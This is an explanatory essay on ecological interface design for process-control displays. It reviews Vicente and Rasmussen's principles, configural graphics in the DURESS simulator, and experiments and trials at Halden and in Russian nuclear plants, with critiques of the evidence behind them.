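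Ignorance might explain some of this, such as why children who learn about numbers from a line marked 0, 1, 2, 3 often think there are no numbers, or only one, between two marks. But Hollnagel's engineers and the technical experts who used the fault trees had the knowledge and still went by what the picture showed.

This argument appears to conflict with the purpose of the method, because perception works only in familiar situations and the displays are meant for events that nobody has met before. Vicente and Rasmussen answer that operators use one display for one plant over many years, so they can become familiar with its constraints even if a particular fault is new. An operator who has watched inflow, outflow and level move together thousands of times may see at once that they no longer do, even if this leak is new. This is a good answer for detecting a fault but a less convincing one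 for deciding what to do next, where the operator may have no practised response. Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that the same display must also support reasoning.

### Three principles and one reservoir

From this they derive three principles, one for each level of the skills, rules, knowledge scheme. Their display for DURESS, the simulated plant with two heated reservoirs, shows each principle in practice.

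The first principle supports practised movement. Operators should act directly on the display, and its parts should combine in the same way that skilled movements do. In DURESS the operator changes a valve by dragging a small triangle along its scale, and switches a pump by clicking on it. Movements combine with practice much as they do in music, where a beginner reads and plays one note at a time and an experienced player reads a group of notes and plays them as one movement. Likewise, a new operator might watch a single valve and its flow, while an experienced one might adjust two valves together and watch the balance between inflow and outflow. The display therefore needs to show both the separate flows and the balance.

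DURESS follows this principle only partly. An operator can see the balance but cannot drag it, because only individual components have controls. Vicente and Rasmussen would like operators to be able to command a function such as "hold the volume steady" and leave the valves to a controller. They note that this would be hard to build when the reservoirs share feedwater streams.

According to the second principle, each constraint should have its own cue, and the cue should always mean the same thing. The water level reading at Three Mile Island violated this principle because a high level could mean either plenty of water or boiling coolant.

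The third principle is to display the abstraction hierarchy as an external model of the plant. The DURESS display covers all five levels on one screen by showing, for each reservoir, the target temperature range, the mass and energy balances, the flow and heating rates, the equipment settings and the pipe layout.

The graphic for temperature shows how the levels connect. Stored energy appears as a height on a vertical scale. A horizontal line runs from that height to a diagonal, then turns down to the temperature scale. The volume of water sets the steepness of the diagonal, so the line lands at the energy divided by the volume, which is proportional to temperature. Suppose the water is at 40 °C and the volume rises by a quarter while the stored energy stays the same, as it would if the new water arrived at 0 °C. The diagonal becomes a quarter steeper, and the line now lands at 40 / 1.25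 = 32 °C. An operator can see that the water cooled because its volume rose, not because of a problem with the heater.

Vicente and Rasmussen cite experiments with puzzles to support the third principle. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon found that an external picture of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, can help by reducing what people must remember. But Gick and Holyoak's diagram did not help people solve a problem about treating a tumour with rays, while a later diagram by Beveridge and Parkins did, because it made the critical features stand out. These are small puzzles with known answers, so they support the principle only indirectly.

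The principles may also conflict. Vicente and Rasmussen concede in a footnote to their 1990 paper that the display easiest to take in at a glance may not be the best for solving problems. If designers have to choose, Vicente and Rasmussen want them to favour problem solving, because the danger is greatest when operators have to work something out.

### Configural displays and the sloping line

The temperature graphic is a configural display, in which several variables combine into one shape. The shape has emergent features, which are visible properties, such as slope or symmetry, that no single variable has. A useful emergent feature corresponds to something that matters in the process, and researchers call this correspondence semantic mapping. Configural displays also keep the individual values visible. The essay *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* illustrates this with a display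 that shows doctors a patient's overall risk of heart disease together with the contribution of each test result, so they can see which result is raising the risk, which a single risk score would hide.

The DURESS display shows the mass balance in a similar way. A horizontal bar at the top shows the inflow, and another at the bottom shows the outflow. Both start from the same left edge, and a line joins their right ends. Vicente and Rasmussen compare the figure to a funnel. If the top is wider than the bottom, more water enters than leaves and the tank should fill. The further the line leans from the vertical, the faster the volume should change. A scale at the side shows the volume itself.

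In an invented example, Reservoir 1 holds 600 kilograms of water at 40 °C. Each second, 5 kilograms flow in at 10 °C and 5 kilograms flow out, while the heater supplies 628 kilowatts. The graphic is 8 centimetres high and uses a scale of 1 centimetre for each kilogram a second, so both bars are 5 centimetres long and the line is upright.

When a blockage halves the inflow, the top bar shrinks to 2.5 centimetres and the line tilts by about 17 degrees. The tank loses 2.5 kilograms a second, so after a minute it holds 450 kilograms. The line and the volume scale agree, and the operator can see that the problem is in the supply.

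If the tank leaks 2 kilograms a second through a crack, the meters on the pipes still show 5 in and 5 out, and the line stays upright. But the level falls, and after a minute the tank holds 480 kilograms. An upright line beside a falling level therefore means that the tank is leaking or a meter is inaccurate.

To notice this mismatch, the operator has to compare the line with a movement that is slow in a large tank. A designer could make this easier by adding a second line whose tilt shows the measured change in volume. In normal operation the two lines would overlap. A leak would separate them, and the gap would show the size of the leak.

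### A polygon that loses its symmetry

Another common configural display is a polygon. Each variable has a spoke running out from the centre, and a line joins the values on neighbouring spokes. A polygon for Reservoir 1 could have six spokes, for inflow, outflow, volume, temperature, heater power and feedwater temperature. The designer scales each spoke so that the normal value lies the same distance from the centre, which makes the figure a regular hexagon when everything is normal.

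A minute after the blockage, the hexagon is visibly lopsided. The inflow corner has moved halfway to the centre and the volume corner a quarter of the way. The temperature corner has moved outwards because the heater is now warming less water. If the water is well mixed and loses no heat to its surroundings, the energy balance gives a temperature of 47.5 °C, or 119 percent of normal.

| After one minute | Line between flows | Volume | Hexagon |
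|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Upright | Steady at 600 kg | Regular |
| Inflow half blocked | Tilted | Falling, now 450 kg | Inflow 50%, volume 75%, temperature 119% |
| Leak of 2 kg a second | Upright | Falling, now 480 kg | Volume 80%, others 100% |
| Operator has chosen to hold less water | Upright | Steady at 480 kg | Volume 80%, others 100% |

In the last two rows, a leak and a deliberate choice give the polygon exactly the same shape, because its corners show how far each variable is from its usual value, not whether the variables still obey the mass balance. The sloping line, read together with the volume scale, distinguishes the two cases. A polygon is therefore a reasonable way to draw attention to an unusual state, especially in a plant that spends most of its time in one condition, but it explains that state poorly and looks abnormal during every start-up.

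### Striking shapes that mean nothing

A bad mapping can make this much worse. Suppose the designer scales the same six spokes to the full range of each instrument: 0 to 10 for the two flows, 0 to 800 kilograms for the volume, 0 to 100 °C for the water, 0 to 1,000 kilowatts for the heater and 0 to 20 °C for the feedwater. In normal operation the corners lie at 50, 50, 75, 40, 63 and 50 percent, so the hexagon is lopsided. The most striking shape on the screen, a regular hexagon, appears when every instrument is at the middle of its range. The tank then holds 400 kilograms of water at 50 °C, which is 10 degrees too hot, and the operator should correct it.

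The order of the spokes also affects the shape. After the blockage, the low inflow and the low volume make one large dent if their spokes are adjacent, and two smaller dents if they are not. An operator might reasonably take these shapes for different faults, even though only the designer's ordering of the spokes differs.

Changing the units is a quick way to test a shape. If the temperature spoke used degrees Fahrenheit, the corner would stick out by 13 percent instead of 19, since 117.5 is 113 percent of 104. The size of the bulge therefore depends partly on the scale. The line between the flows passes the test, because measuring both flows in pounds makes both bars grow in proportion, and an upright line stays upright.

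### Experiments on emergent features

In the 1980s, many researchers expected that variables people had to combine would be best shown as a single object. The psychologists Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell developed this idea into the proximity compatibility principle. It says that a display should group information people need to combine, for example by placing it close together, giving it the same colour or making it part of one object. If people need to attend to one value alone, the display should keep it separate.

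In *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display*, Wickens (1989) applied the principle to judging when an aircraft will stall, using space and colour to relate the readings. The principle suits this task because no single instrument gives the answer. An aircraft that stalls at 60 knots in level flight stalls at about 85 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees, so a pilot has to consider speed and bank together.

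In earlier research, people had done better with a triangle whose shape depended on several variables than with a bar graph. *Object vs Separate Displays for Process Failure Detection* (Buttigieg, Sanderson and Flach, 1988) challenged the idea that this benefit came from showing the variables as a single object. Buttigieg and colleagues redesigned the bar graph to give it a strong emergent feature corresponding to the relation people needed to check. People then did better with the bars than with the triangle, even though the task required them to combine the values. Separate bars can have an emergent feature if, for instance, their tops line up only while the process is normal.

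This result gives designers of ecological displays a more specific goal than closeness. The variables of a constraint should form a visible pattern that changes when the constraint breaks, whether or not they belong to one object. The two goals usually lead to similar screens, since bars have to be near each other before anyone can see that their tops line up. But an object with a poor mapping can meet the goal of closeness and still mislead, as the badly scaled hexagon does by keeping six variables as close together as possible without showing their constraint clearly.

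Later experiments showed that a good mapping may not be enough. *The Complex Role of Perceptual Organization in Visual Display Design Theory* (1992) reports two experiments testing the prediction that people would detect failures better with a well-mapped emergent feature than with either of two alternative displays. The first found no difference in speed or accuracy, and the researchers suspected that participants had not discovered what the feature meant. In the second, they explained the feature's meaning and advised participants how to use it, and the display then made a significant difference.

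The first of these experiments is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good display makes the process visible without further help. It fits better with Norman's view that people have to learn what a shape stands for. An experiment with untrained participants may therefore underestimate a display, and designers should not expect operators to discover a mapping unaided during an emergency. The result does not count against using such displays in control rooms, where operators receive months of training, and Vicente and Rasmussen themselves say that operators need instruction as well as experience.

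The choice of format probably matters most when the situation is unclear, and matters little when a reading plainly indicates one condition. Coury (1992) cites several studies in which presenting the same data differently had a large effect on performance, particularly when the state of the system was uncertain.

### Beltracchi's steam cycle display

Leo Beltracchi designed an overview display for nuclear plants that applies these ideas to a whole power cycle. Most nuclear plants turn heat into motion through the Rankine cycle: a pump raises the pressure of water, heat boils it, the steam drives a turbine, and a condenser turns the steam back into water. Engineers often plot this cycle with temperature on the vertical axis and entropy on the horizontal one. (Entropy is a property of the water that rises as it takes in heat and falls as it gives heat off.)

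On this plot the cycle forms a closed loop. The line climbs as the water warms, runs level while it boils at constant temperature, drops as the steam expands through the turbine, and runs back along the bottom as the steam condenses. A dome-shaped curve behind the loop marks where boiling begins and ends. Water is liquid to the left of the dome, a mixture of liquid and steam under it, and entirely steam to the right. Engineering students use this diagram to learn how a power plant works, and Beltracchi used it to show what a plant was doing at that moment.

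Vicente and Rasmussen consider the display consistent with their second principle and mention it in connection with Three Mile Island, where the operators needed to see that the coolant had reached its boiling point. According to steam tables, water boils at about 647 °F at the plant's normal pressure of 2,155 pounds per square inch, so coolant at 600 °F has a margin of 47 degrees. If the pressure falls to 1,500, the boiling point falls to about 596 °F and the margin is gone. On a plot with temperature as its vertical axis, an operator could watch the gap between the two temperatures close, and the water level in the pressurizer would no longer be the only obvious cue.

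This is an argument from hindsight, and nobody can know whether that crew would have believed the plot over the level gauge. Evidence from the display's use is also limited. In 1990 Vicente and Rasmussen reported that a real plant had installed it and that operators had received it well, citing a paper by Lindsay and Staffon on the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II. That is encouraging for a display that resembles a thermodynamics textbook diagram, but operators' approval does not show that they found faults sooner.

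### Clutter and the cost of reading single values

Shapes are worse than digits for reading exact values. Suppose the mass-balance graphic shows 5 kilograms a second flowing in and 5.2 flowing out. The bottom bar is 2 millimetres longer than the top one and the line tilts by about 1.4 degrees, which an operator could easily miss. If this continued, the tank would be empty in 50 minutes. The printed figures 5.0 and 5.2 would make the difference obvious to anyone who read them. Operators also need exact values to follow a procedure, fill in a log or tell a colleague the temperature over the phone.

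The usual solution is to print the number beside its bar. This is consistent with the proximity compatibility principle, because the shape helps people combine values and the number helps them read a single value. But the numbers fill more of the screen. An ecological display already contains more than a conventional one, and designers are often tempted to include anything that might be useful.

Clutter slows down a search and also creates accidental patterns. Ten bars form 45 pairs, and any two side by side may line up by chance. An operator cannot tell by looking at the screen which alignments the designer intended. Designers can reduce this problem by separating unrelated graphics, using faint colours for scales and borders, and reserving the strongest visual features for the most important constraints.

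Designers can also move detail to other screens, but Burns's power plant experiment suggests that operators diagnose problems less well when they cannot see related data together. A reasonable compromise is to keep all the variables of one constraint on the same screen and, if there isn't enough room, move the settings of individual components to a second screen. DURESS is small enough that everything fits on one screen.

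## Testing the method in the laboratory with DURESS

Vicente and Rasmussen used analysis to decide what the display for DURESS, the simulated plant with two heated reservoirs, should contain. Vicente then tested whether the display helped people understand the plant better. As far as he and Rasmussen knew, nobody had previously compared a display based on the abstraction hierarchy with any other kind.

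### What the two displays showed

In *Memory recall in a process control system*, Vicente (1992) compared two displays. The physical display (P) was a diagram of the pipes and equipment with 16 values on it. The physical and functional display (P+F) showed the same 16 values and 18 more.

| Values | P | P+F |
|---|---|---|
| Settings of valves, pumps and heaters | 10 | 10 |
| Temperature, volume and demand for each reservoir | 6 | 6 |
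| Flow through each valve and pump | 0 | 8 |
| Heat delivered by each heater | 0 | 2 |
| Water entering each reservoir | 0 | 2 |
| Energy entering, stored in and leaving each reservoir | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 34 |

P+F also showed the mass and energy balances as shapes. This meant the two displays differed in both content and form, so a better result with P+F could come from either.

While the plant works normally, a person can calculate the 18 extra values from the 16 on the P display. During a fault the calculation can go wrong. Suppose two open valves each supply Reservoir 1 with 3 kilograms of water a second, and users draw 6. The reservoir will lose 3 kilograms a second if one valve blocks, or if the reservoir cracks and leaks at that rate. On the P display, the valve settings, the demand and the falling volume look the same in both cases. Only the temperature differs, because after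 a blockage the heater has less cold water to warm and the reservoir slowly gets hotter. The P+F display shows the blocked valve with an open setting beside a flow of zero.

P could not have shown this however it was drawn, because it had no flow readings. Yet flow meters are ordinary instruments, and a traditional panel like those Vicente and Rasmussen criticised, with one indicator for each sensor, would show the flows. P was therefore a poorer display than the conventional panel that ecological design was supposed to improve on, and it is easier to outperform P than a well-equipped control room.

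### Thirty seconds to understand a plant

Researchers usually test control room displays by putting experienced operators through emergencies in a simulator. Vicente objected that operators have practised these emergencies so often that they recognise them from familiar cues, so the test shows little about whether a display helps them reason. He instead borrowed a method from chess research. Adriaan de Groot had shown players a position from a game for a few seconds, and masters could then rebuild it almost perfectly while weaker players could not. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the masters did no better than novices. Masters evidently remembered real positions well because they understood them. By the same reasoning, people should remember the state of a plant better if the display has helped them understand it.

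Vicente recruited 24 graduate students. The 12 he called experts were studying mechanical or nuclear engineering and had taken about five courses each in physics and in thermodynamics or related subjects. The 12 novices had never majored in science or engineering. On a test of 20 questions about heat and flow in DURESS, the experts averaged 14.7 and the novices 9.6. None of the experts had run DURESS before, because Vicente wanted people who knew the theory but could not rely on having seen the display's patterns.

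Each participant used one display for two sessions and then the other for two more, with half of them starting on P. A session had ten sequences, each lasting 25 to 30 seconds, and participants watched without controlling anything. Five sequences came from the simulation:

- a steady plant
- a reservoir whose volume was changing because supply and demand differed
- a leaking reservoir
- a completely blocked valve
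- a change in the temperature of the incoming water

The other five were physically impossible. After each sequence the screen went blank. The participant then estimated the final value of all 34 variables by clicking on a grid of bars that resembled neither display. People who had just used P had not seen 18 of these values but still had to estimate them. All participants then said whether the sequence obeyed the plant's principles, whether there was a fault and, if so, what it was. Vicente gave them no feedback and did not tell them which faults to expect.

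He treated the first session with each display as practice and analysed only the second. Participants diagnosed the plant significantly better with P+F, whether he scored them on telling possible sequences from impossible ones, on separating normal, faulty and impossible sequences, or on naming the exact type of event. On the last and hardest of these, the individual results were as follows:

| | Better with P+F | Better with P | No difference |
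|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Novices | 7 | 4 | 1 |

In their 1992 summary, Vicente and Rasmussen attributed the improvement "primarily" to the experts, and these counts suggest the same. But when Vicente compared average scores using a standard analysis of variance, he found no significant difference between the two groups' gains. He found one only when he counted how many people in each group did better with each display, and even then not for the easiest discrimination. He argued that the novices' scores varied so much that they hid the effect in the averages, and he thought the counts deserved more weight. That is reasonable, but the evidence that experts gained more is still much weaker than the evidence that P+F helped overall.

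Each person's diagnosis score with each display also rests on only ten sequences, three of which contained a fault. Participants had already seen each type of fault at least once before the sessions that counted, because every session contained one leak, one blocked valve and one change in water temperature. They had received no feedback on their earlier answers, which made the patterns harder to learn. Even so, the experiment tested reasoning about unfamiliar faults more than it tested reasoning about faults that nobody had foreseen.

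### What the impossible sequences can prove

To make the impossible sequences, Vicente took the recorded movements of the variables in the lawful ones and shuffled them between sequences. A volume might rise as it had in one recording while the inflow behaved as it had in another. Each variable moved as plausibly as before, but the variables no longer fitted together. (The shuffling left a few relations partly intact. Flow through a stream's pump still tended to exceed flow through the later valves, for example.)

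The shuffled sequences serve the same purpose in DURESS as scattered pieces do in chess. People remembered lawful sequences better than impossible ones. The screen uses the same bars and lines for both, so its attractiveness or legibility can't be the whole explanation. Vicente and Rasmussen concluded that the advantage of P+F on lawful sequences could not come from its visual form, and that at least part of it must come from the added levels of the hierarchy.

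This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The shapes on P+F reflect the plant's laws, so their visual form should help most when those laws hold. A sloping line meant to show that a level will fall, for example, is useless if the level moves at random. An advantage on lawful sequences could therefore come from the graphics as well as from the extra data.

Another problem is that which display looks better for memory depends on which variables a researcher counts. People remembered the 18 functional variables better with P+F than with P, but this was true of the impossible sequences too, so some of the gain must come simply from having seen the numbers. For the 16 variables that both displays contained, memory was better with P, presumably because people had fewer things to look at.

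Vicente answered that the functional variables mattered more for diagnosis. Across the 24 participants, those who did better at diagnosis tended to remember functional variables more accurately. For the easiest discrimination, the correlation between diagnosis and memory error was −0.41 for functional variables and a statistically nonsignificant −0.20 for physical variables. But a correlation of −0.41 accounts for only about 17 percent of the variance in diagnosis scores, and the correlations for functional variables narrowly missed significance on the two harder discriminations. Participants who knew more physics may also have been better at both diagnosis and recall. The direct comparison of diagnosis scores is stronger evidence for the display than this correlation.

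Vicente also checked whether the values each person entered were consistent with nine relations that hold while the plant works normally, such as the water entering a reservoir being the sum of the flows from the two streams. With P, people's answers were about equally consistent after lawful and impossible sequences. With P+F, they were much less consistent after impossible sequences, as they should have been, since those sequences broke the relations. People who used P had to fill in the values they couldn't see, perhaps by assuming that the usual relations held, and so may have made impossible plant behavior look lawful. If an operator does this during a fault, the values they fill in will describe a plant that is working normally.

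The experts' advantage in memory also varied with the type of sequence. Their errors were smaller than the novices' by 5.3 percent of the full scale on normal sequences, 3.0 percent on faulty ones and 1.7 percent on impossible ones. Vicente attributed this to the number of relations that remained intact. A leak or a blocked valve breaks only one or two of the nine, so an expert can use the others to make sense of an unfamiliar event. This lends some support to the idea behind ecological design that knowledge of constraints remains useful even when a procedure no longer applies.

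### From watching to controlling

Real operators control a plant and practise for years, and most are not physicists. Vicente and Rasmussen therefore proposed giving people without expert knowledge extensive practice at controlling DURESS with one of the two displays. Researchers did this with DURESS II, an interactive version of the simulation.

For a 1996 paper, Pawlak and Vicente had people control the simulated plant for about an hour each weekday over a month. The P and P+F groups performed about equally well while the plant was normal, but when faults occurred, the P+F group detected them faster and diagnosed them more accurately. When participants had to do a second task at the same time, P interfered more with verbal tasks and P+F more with spatial ones. P+F also had shortcomings. Its shapes showed only the present state, so Pawlak and Vicente recommended adding a record of recent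 values.

Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente then extended the practice to six months. Only six people took part, three with each display, and they started up the plant, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with faults. In their 1996 paper on skill, they reported no significant difference between the displays in the average time to complete a normal task. But people using the P display occasionally took more than twice as long as usual, even after more than five months. Those rare slow runs may matter more to a plant manager than the average. If a task normally takes 10 minutes but one run in 20 takes 25, the average rises by only 45 seconds, and a comparison of averages could easily miss the difference.

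*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, a conference paper on the six-month study, covers both routine and non-routine faults. Overall, participants using the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and acted faster to offset their effects. The paper also reports large differences between individuals. With three people in each group, one unusually able or careless participant can shift a group's average considerably, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size.

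Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1998) turned to deep knowledge, meaning participants' understanding of the process, in *A longitudinal study of the effects of ecological interface design*. This matters because a display may help people learn how the plant works, or it may reduce the reasoning they have to do, in which case they will not know what to do without it. Borst, Visser and colleagues read the six-month studies as showing that students who used the ecological display gained both skill and knowledge, but note that the studies reported several limitations.

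Switching displays is one way to test whether an interface teaches operators about the plant or only supports them while they use it. At the end of the six months, each group used the other group's interface. If people trained on P+F still control the plant well with P, they have probably learned something they can use without P+F. If their performance collapses, it depended on the display. Vicente's first experiment, in which everyone changed displays halfway, weakly suggests the first outcome. People who began with P+F remembered the physical variables much better when they moved to P than people who had started on P. Vicente suspected that practice on a crowded display had made the simpler one easier to read, which would not mean that people understood the plant better. The groups also differed in practice, since those who used P second had already spent two sessions on the task.

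### Separating information from graphics

A designer can't tell from any of the comparisons between P and P+F whether to spend money on sensors or on graphics. Two earlier experiments, one with Burns's power plant displays and the other with the bar graph that Buttigieg, Sanderson and Flach redrew, held the data constant and showed that form can make a difference by itself. But neither experiment shows how much of the gain in DURESS came from form.

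A third display would help answer that. It would show all 34 values of P+F as plain numbers or separate bars on the pipe diagram.

| Display | Values | Form |
|---|---|---|
| P | 16 | Pipe diagram |
| Third display | 34 | Pipe diagram with separate readings |
| P+F | 34 | Pipe diagram with balances drawn as shapes |

The difference in performance between P and the third display would measure the benefit of the added information, and the difference between the third display and P+F would measure the benefit of the shapes. Suppose people correctly diagnose 4 faults out of 10 with P, 6 with the third display and 7 with P+F. Two of the three extra diagnoses would then come from the information, so a company with these results should buy flow meters before it improves its graphics.

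A fourth display with shapes but only the 16 values of P would complete the set, but it could not draw the mass balance properly because P contains no measured inflow. The designer could calculate the inflow from the valve settings, but then a blocked valve would appear to be delivering water. The shapes depend on information that P lacks, so it makes little sense to ask how well they would work without it.

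Ecological interface design prescribes both the content and the form of a display, so the P and P+F experiments are a legitimate test of whether the whole package works, even though they confound the two. They can't show which part is responsible for any benefit, or whether an ordinary display with the same readings would do nearly as well.

### How to run a fair test

The comparison display should be the best that a competent designer could produce by another method, using the same sensors. If the ecological display needs instruments that the other lacks, researchers should say so and count them as part of its cost. Ideally, someone other than the method's inventors would design the comparison display. Vicente took part in the DURESS experiments above, and a designer who expects one display to perform worse may unintentionally put less effort into it.

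Both groups need enough training to perform steadily. The training should explain what the shapes mean, since people may not work this out unaided. If the P+F group learns about energy balances while being shown the graphics, the P group should learn about them too, so that neither group gets extra physics lessons.

Large individual differences call for larger groups than the six-month study had. Imagine that a display shortens diagnosis by 30 seconds on average, and that the standard deviation between people using the same display is also 30 seconds. With *n* people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

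30 × √(2/*n*)

For *n* = 3 this is about 24 seconds, nearly as large as the effect. With about 17 people in each group, the researchers would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent level. Fewer people are needed if each person uses both displays, but Vicente found that experience with one display affects performance on the other.

Faults need particular care if the test is to measure how participants handle unanticipated events. An independent engineer should choose them and keep them secret until the displays are finished, so that nobody can design for them. Each participant should meet a given fault only once, because it is no longer unanticipated the second time. To avoid testing the ecological display only where it should work, the set should also include some faults that none of the display's relations would reveal, such as a seized pump that is switched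 off.

Detection, diagnosis and recovery need separate measures. For detection, researchers should record false alarms on normal runs as well as how long participants take to notice real faults, since a participant who reports a fault every time will never miss one. They also have to account for participants who never notice a fault. Suppose all ten people using one display find a leak, in 60 seconds on average, while only five of the ten using another find it, in 40 seconds on average. The average of the recorded times would favour the second display, although half of its users missed the leak.

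Diagnosis scores should distinguish a vague answer from a precise one, as Vicente's three levels did. An operator can also recover without diagnosing the fault. If Reservoir 1 leaks 2 kilograms a second, the operator can open a valve until an extra 2 kilograms a second flow in. The level stops falling, the users get their water and the trial counts as a success, even though the reservoir is still leaking. Researchers should therefore record whether the operator returned the plant to its goals, how long this took and whether any equipment was damaged. They should ask separately what the operator believed had happened.

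## Trials in nuclear and petrochemical plants

In the laboratory tests, one person runs DURESS, a simulated plant, from a single screen that shows the whole process. In a power station, a crew shares thousands of readings spread over many screens and panels. Alarms alert them to problems, and written procedures cover most of the events that designers expected. An ecological display has to help in ways these existing tools do not, and its users have spent years learning to read other displays.

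Tuchkov, Povarov and colleagues, in *Development and validation of the interactive unit start-up procedure*, describe operators at Russia's Novovoronezh II nuclear plant as overloaded because the control system of its newer reactor type produces far more information than that of the previous type. To address this, they developed an interactive start-up procedure, which supports a known task but does not address unexpected events.

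Early research on ecological displays provides little evidence about nuclear and petrochemical control rooms. Of the 12 earlier experiments that Ham and Yoon list in *Design of Information Content and Layout for Process Control*, 9 used only students. One exception was a 1995 study by Itoh, Sakuma and Monta, in which experienced operators diagnosed faults in a boiling-water reactor, where water boils in the core and the steam drives the turbine. Their display, which was meant for emergencies, combined the steam-cycle loop that Beltracchi had used with diagrams of the mass and energy balances. Anokhin, Ivkin and Dorokhovich (2017), in *Application of Ecological Interface Design in NPP Operator Support System*, report that participants typically commented that the display would help a novice build a mental model of the plant but was too crowded to understand easily.

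### Levels and links without graphics

The DURESS experiments could not separate the benefit of extra information from the benefit of drawing it well. Ham and Yoon (2000), in *The Effects of Providing Functionally Abstracted Information in Process Control Tasks*, isolated the effect of the information by showing everything as text and numbers. They simulated the secondary cooling system of a nuclear plant, which uses the reactor's heat to make steam, drives the turbines with that steam and returns the condensed water.

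Every display showed the plant's purposes and the physical state of its components. Some added generalized functions, such as heating and mass flow, or abstract functions, here the mass and energy balances. One layout also grouped the items by their means-ends links, so a balance appeared with the functions and equipment that served it.

| Task | Displays compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose faults | Physical only; with generalized functions; with abstract functions | Generalized functions best, then abstract functions, then physical only |
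| Diagnose faults | Generalized functions; both kinds; both kinds, grouped by links | No clear difference |
| Run the plant while diagnosing faults and offsetting their effects | The same three, with the links made more explicit | Grouped display best, then both kinds ungrouped, then generalized functions only |

The top row suggests that a level of the hierarchy is less useful when the level beneath it is missing. Participants with only the abstract functions could see that a steam generator's mass balance was off and what state each pump and valve was in, but they couldn't see the flow function that connects the two. Ham and Yoon offer this explanation, but they also consider a simpler one, that diagnosis depended more on the flows than on the balances.

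The bottom row is the best evidence that showing the links helps. But Ham and Yoon had revised the grouped display after the previous experiment, so it is unclear whether the harder task or the better layout made the difference. The grouping also partly followed the plant's subsystems, so part-whole links may explain some of the benefit. In Ham and Yoon (2001), *The effects of presenting functionally abstracted information in fault diagnosis tasks*, the usefulness of the added functions again depended on how complex the problem was.

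These results partly answer the question that the DURESS experiments left open. Higher-level information can help even when it is shown only as numbers, at least for students doing demanding work. None of the displays had graphics, so it is still unknown how much they would have added.

### Six crews at Halden

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of six licensed crews in a full-scale simulator at the OECD Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The simulator reproduced a working 1,200-megawatt boiling-water reactor, and the crews came from an identical plant. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the researchers analysed only the turbine operators' performance because they had designed ecological displays only for the turbine side of the plant.

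The study compared three sets of displays. The traditional set reproduced the plant's old wall panels on computer screens. For the advanced set, process experts added small trend graphs and some configural graphics to the same piping diagrams. The ecological set came from a work domain analysis, although operators used the traditional screens for any process it did not cover. All three sets had the same alarms and similar controls.

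This comparison is much fairer than the one in DURESS, because experienced engineers had already tried to improve the advanced displays by other means. Operators also got six hours of training on one day and another hour the next morning.

Each crew worked through six scenarios, only three of which procedures could resolve. Every scenario began with five to ten minutes in which something was going wrong but no alarm had sounded. After a short pause, the first alarm came within a minute, and the crew had 30 to 40 minutes to deal with the problem. Process experts had written down in advance what good operators should do, and one of them awarded points as the crew worked. The researchers then adjusted the scores statistically for the operators' self-rated workload.

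| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures cover the event | Little difference | Little difference |
| Procedures do not cover the event | Ecological displays clearly better | Little difference |

The ecological displays had an advantage when operators monitored for events that had no procedure, which is the kind of situation the method is meant to support. They had no advantage when a procedure existed, and the displays did not differ significantly overall. According to Anokhin and colleagues, Burns and other members of the Halden team found a similar pattern for situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what is happening in the plant. The ecological displays helped in scenarios outside the plant's design basis, where operators could not rely on procedures, but not in scenarios within the design basis.

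The result rests on few runs. Each crew ran six scenarios, one for each combination of display and scenario type, so the crucial cell of the table contains only six runs per display. In the statistical test, the effect of the display depended on both the scenario and the phase (*p* = 0.02), and this interaction accounted for 12 percent of the variance. Lau and colleagues located the advantage from a plot of the averages. The experts also had to know about each "unanticipated" event to write its ideal solution for scoring. The events were new to the operators, which matters most, but the scores reward the response that the experts had thought of.

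The ecological displays did not help after the alarm, although theory predicted that they would help then too. Lau and colleagues suggest that operators were by then carrying out a plan they had already chosen, which is largely rule-based work even when no procedure exists. Another possible reason is that the team had not designed new controls for the new displays. Operators used the traditional ones, so the trial did not test Vicente and Rasmussen's principle that people should act directly on the display. This case fits Vicente's warning, repeated by Naikar and Elix, that an ecological interface does not by itself make a whole system adaptive.

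The shared alarms may also have affected the results, because once they sounded, every crew knew that something was wrong, whichever display it had. In a real plant, a crew that noticed a problem ten minutes early might prevent the alarm. The Halden scenarios couldn't show this benefit, because the alarm came soon after the pause in every run.

### A water level that moves the wrong way

Russian engineers chose a narrower problem, controlling the water level in the steam drums of an RBMK, a Soviet-designed reactor. Boiling water from the core flows into four horizontal drums, each about 30 metres long, where the steam separates from the water. At least eight streams meet in a drum. The plant automatically cuts power or shuts down if the water level goes too high or too low. An automatic controller usually keeps the level within limits, but operators take over when it fails or when the reactor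 runs at low power.

The drum's water level can mislead operators much as the pressurizer level misled the crew at Three Mile Island. Adding feedwater, the obvious response to a falling level, can make the level fall further, because feedwater is cooler than the mixture in the drum and condenses some of the steam bubbles. According to steam tables, a kilogram of steam at the drum's pressure takes up about 22 times the volume of a kilogram of water. If 10 kilograms of feedwater condense 1 kilogram of bubbles, the drum gains 11 kilograms of liquid but loses bubbles that took up as much space as 22 kilograms of water. The level therefore drops even though the drum contains more water than before.

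An operator who doesn't expect this adds more feedwater. The extra water heats up as it passes through the reactor, and the level then rises sharply past the upper limit. Anokhin and colleagues found 12 events at three plants in which operators made errors while trying to control the drum level.

The team analysed the unit using a simplified hierarchy with three levels: physical processes such as energy conversion, the functions that carry them out, and the equipment. The model had to include neighbouring equipment as well as the drum, because in a few other events operators had concentrated on the drum and overlooked the level in the condenser or the deaerator (a tank that removes dissolved gas from the feedwater). The team then studied the operators' task and listed the mental work it required, such as adding up flows, comparing them and predicting the level. For each kind of mental work,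 they looked for a graphic that would spare operators from doing it.

The result resembles the sloping line in DURESS, with the steam leaving the drum as the upper bar and the net flow of water as the lower one. The designers had to adapt it for a real plant, where some of the flows in the lower bar can be negative. They subtracted these flows by shifting the whole bar to the left, rather than shortening it as usual. Operators also have to compare the feedwater part of the bar with a minimum below which the plant reacts automatically, so the length of that part has to show the actual flow.

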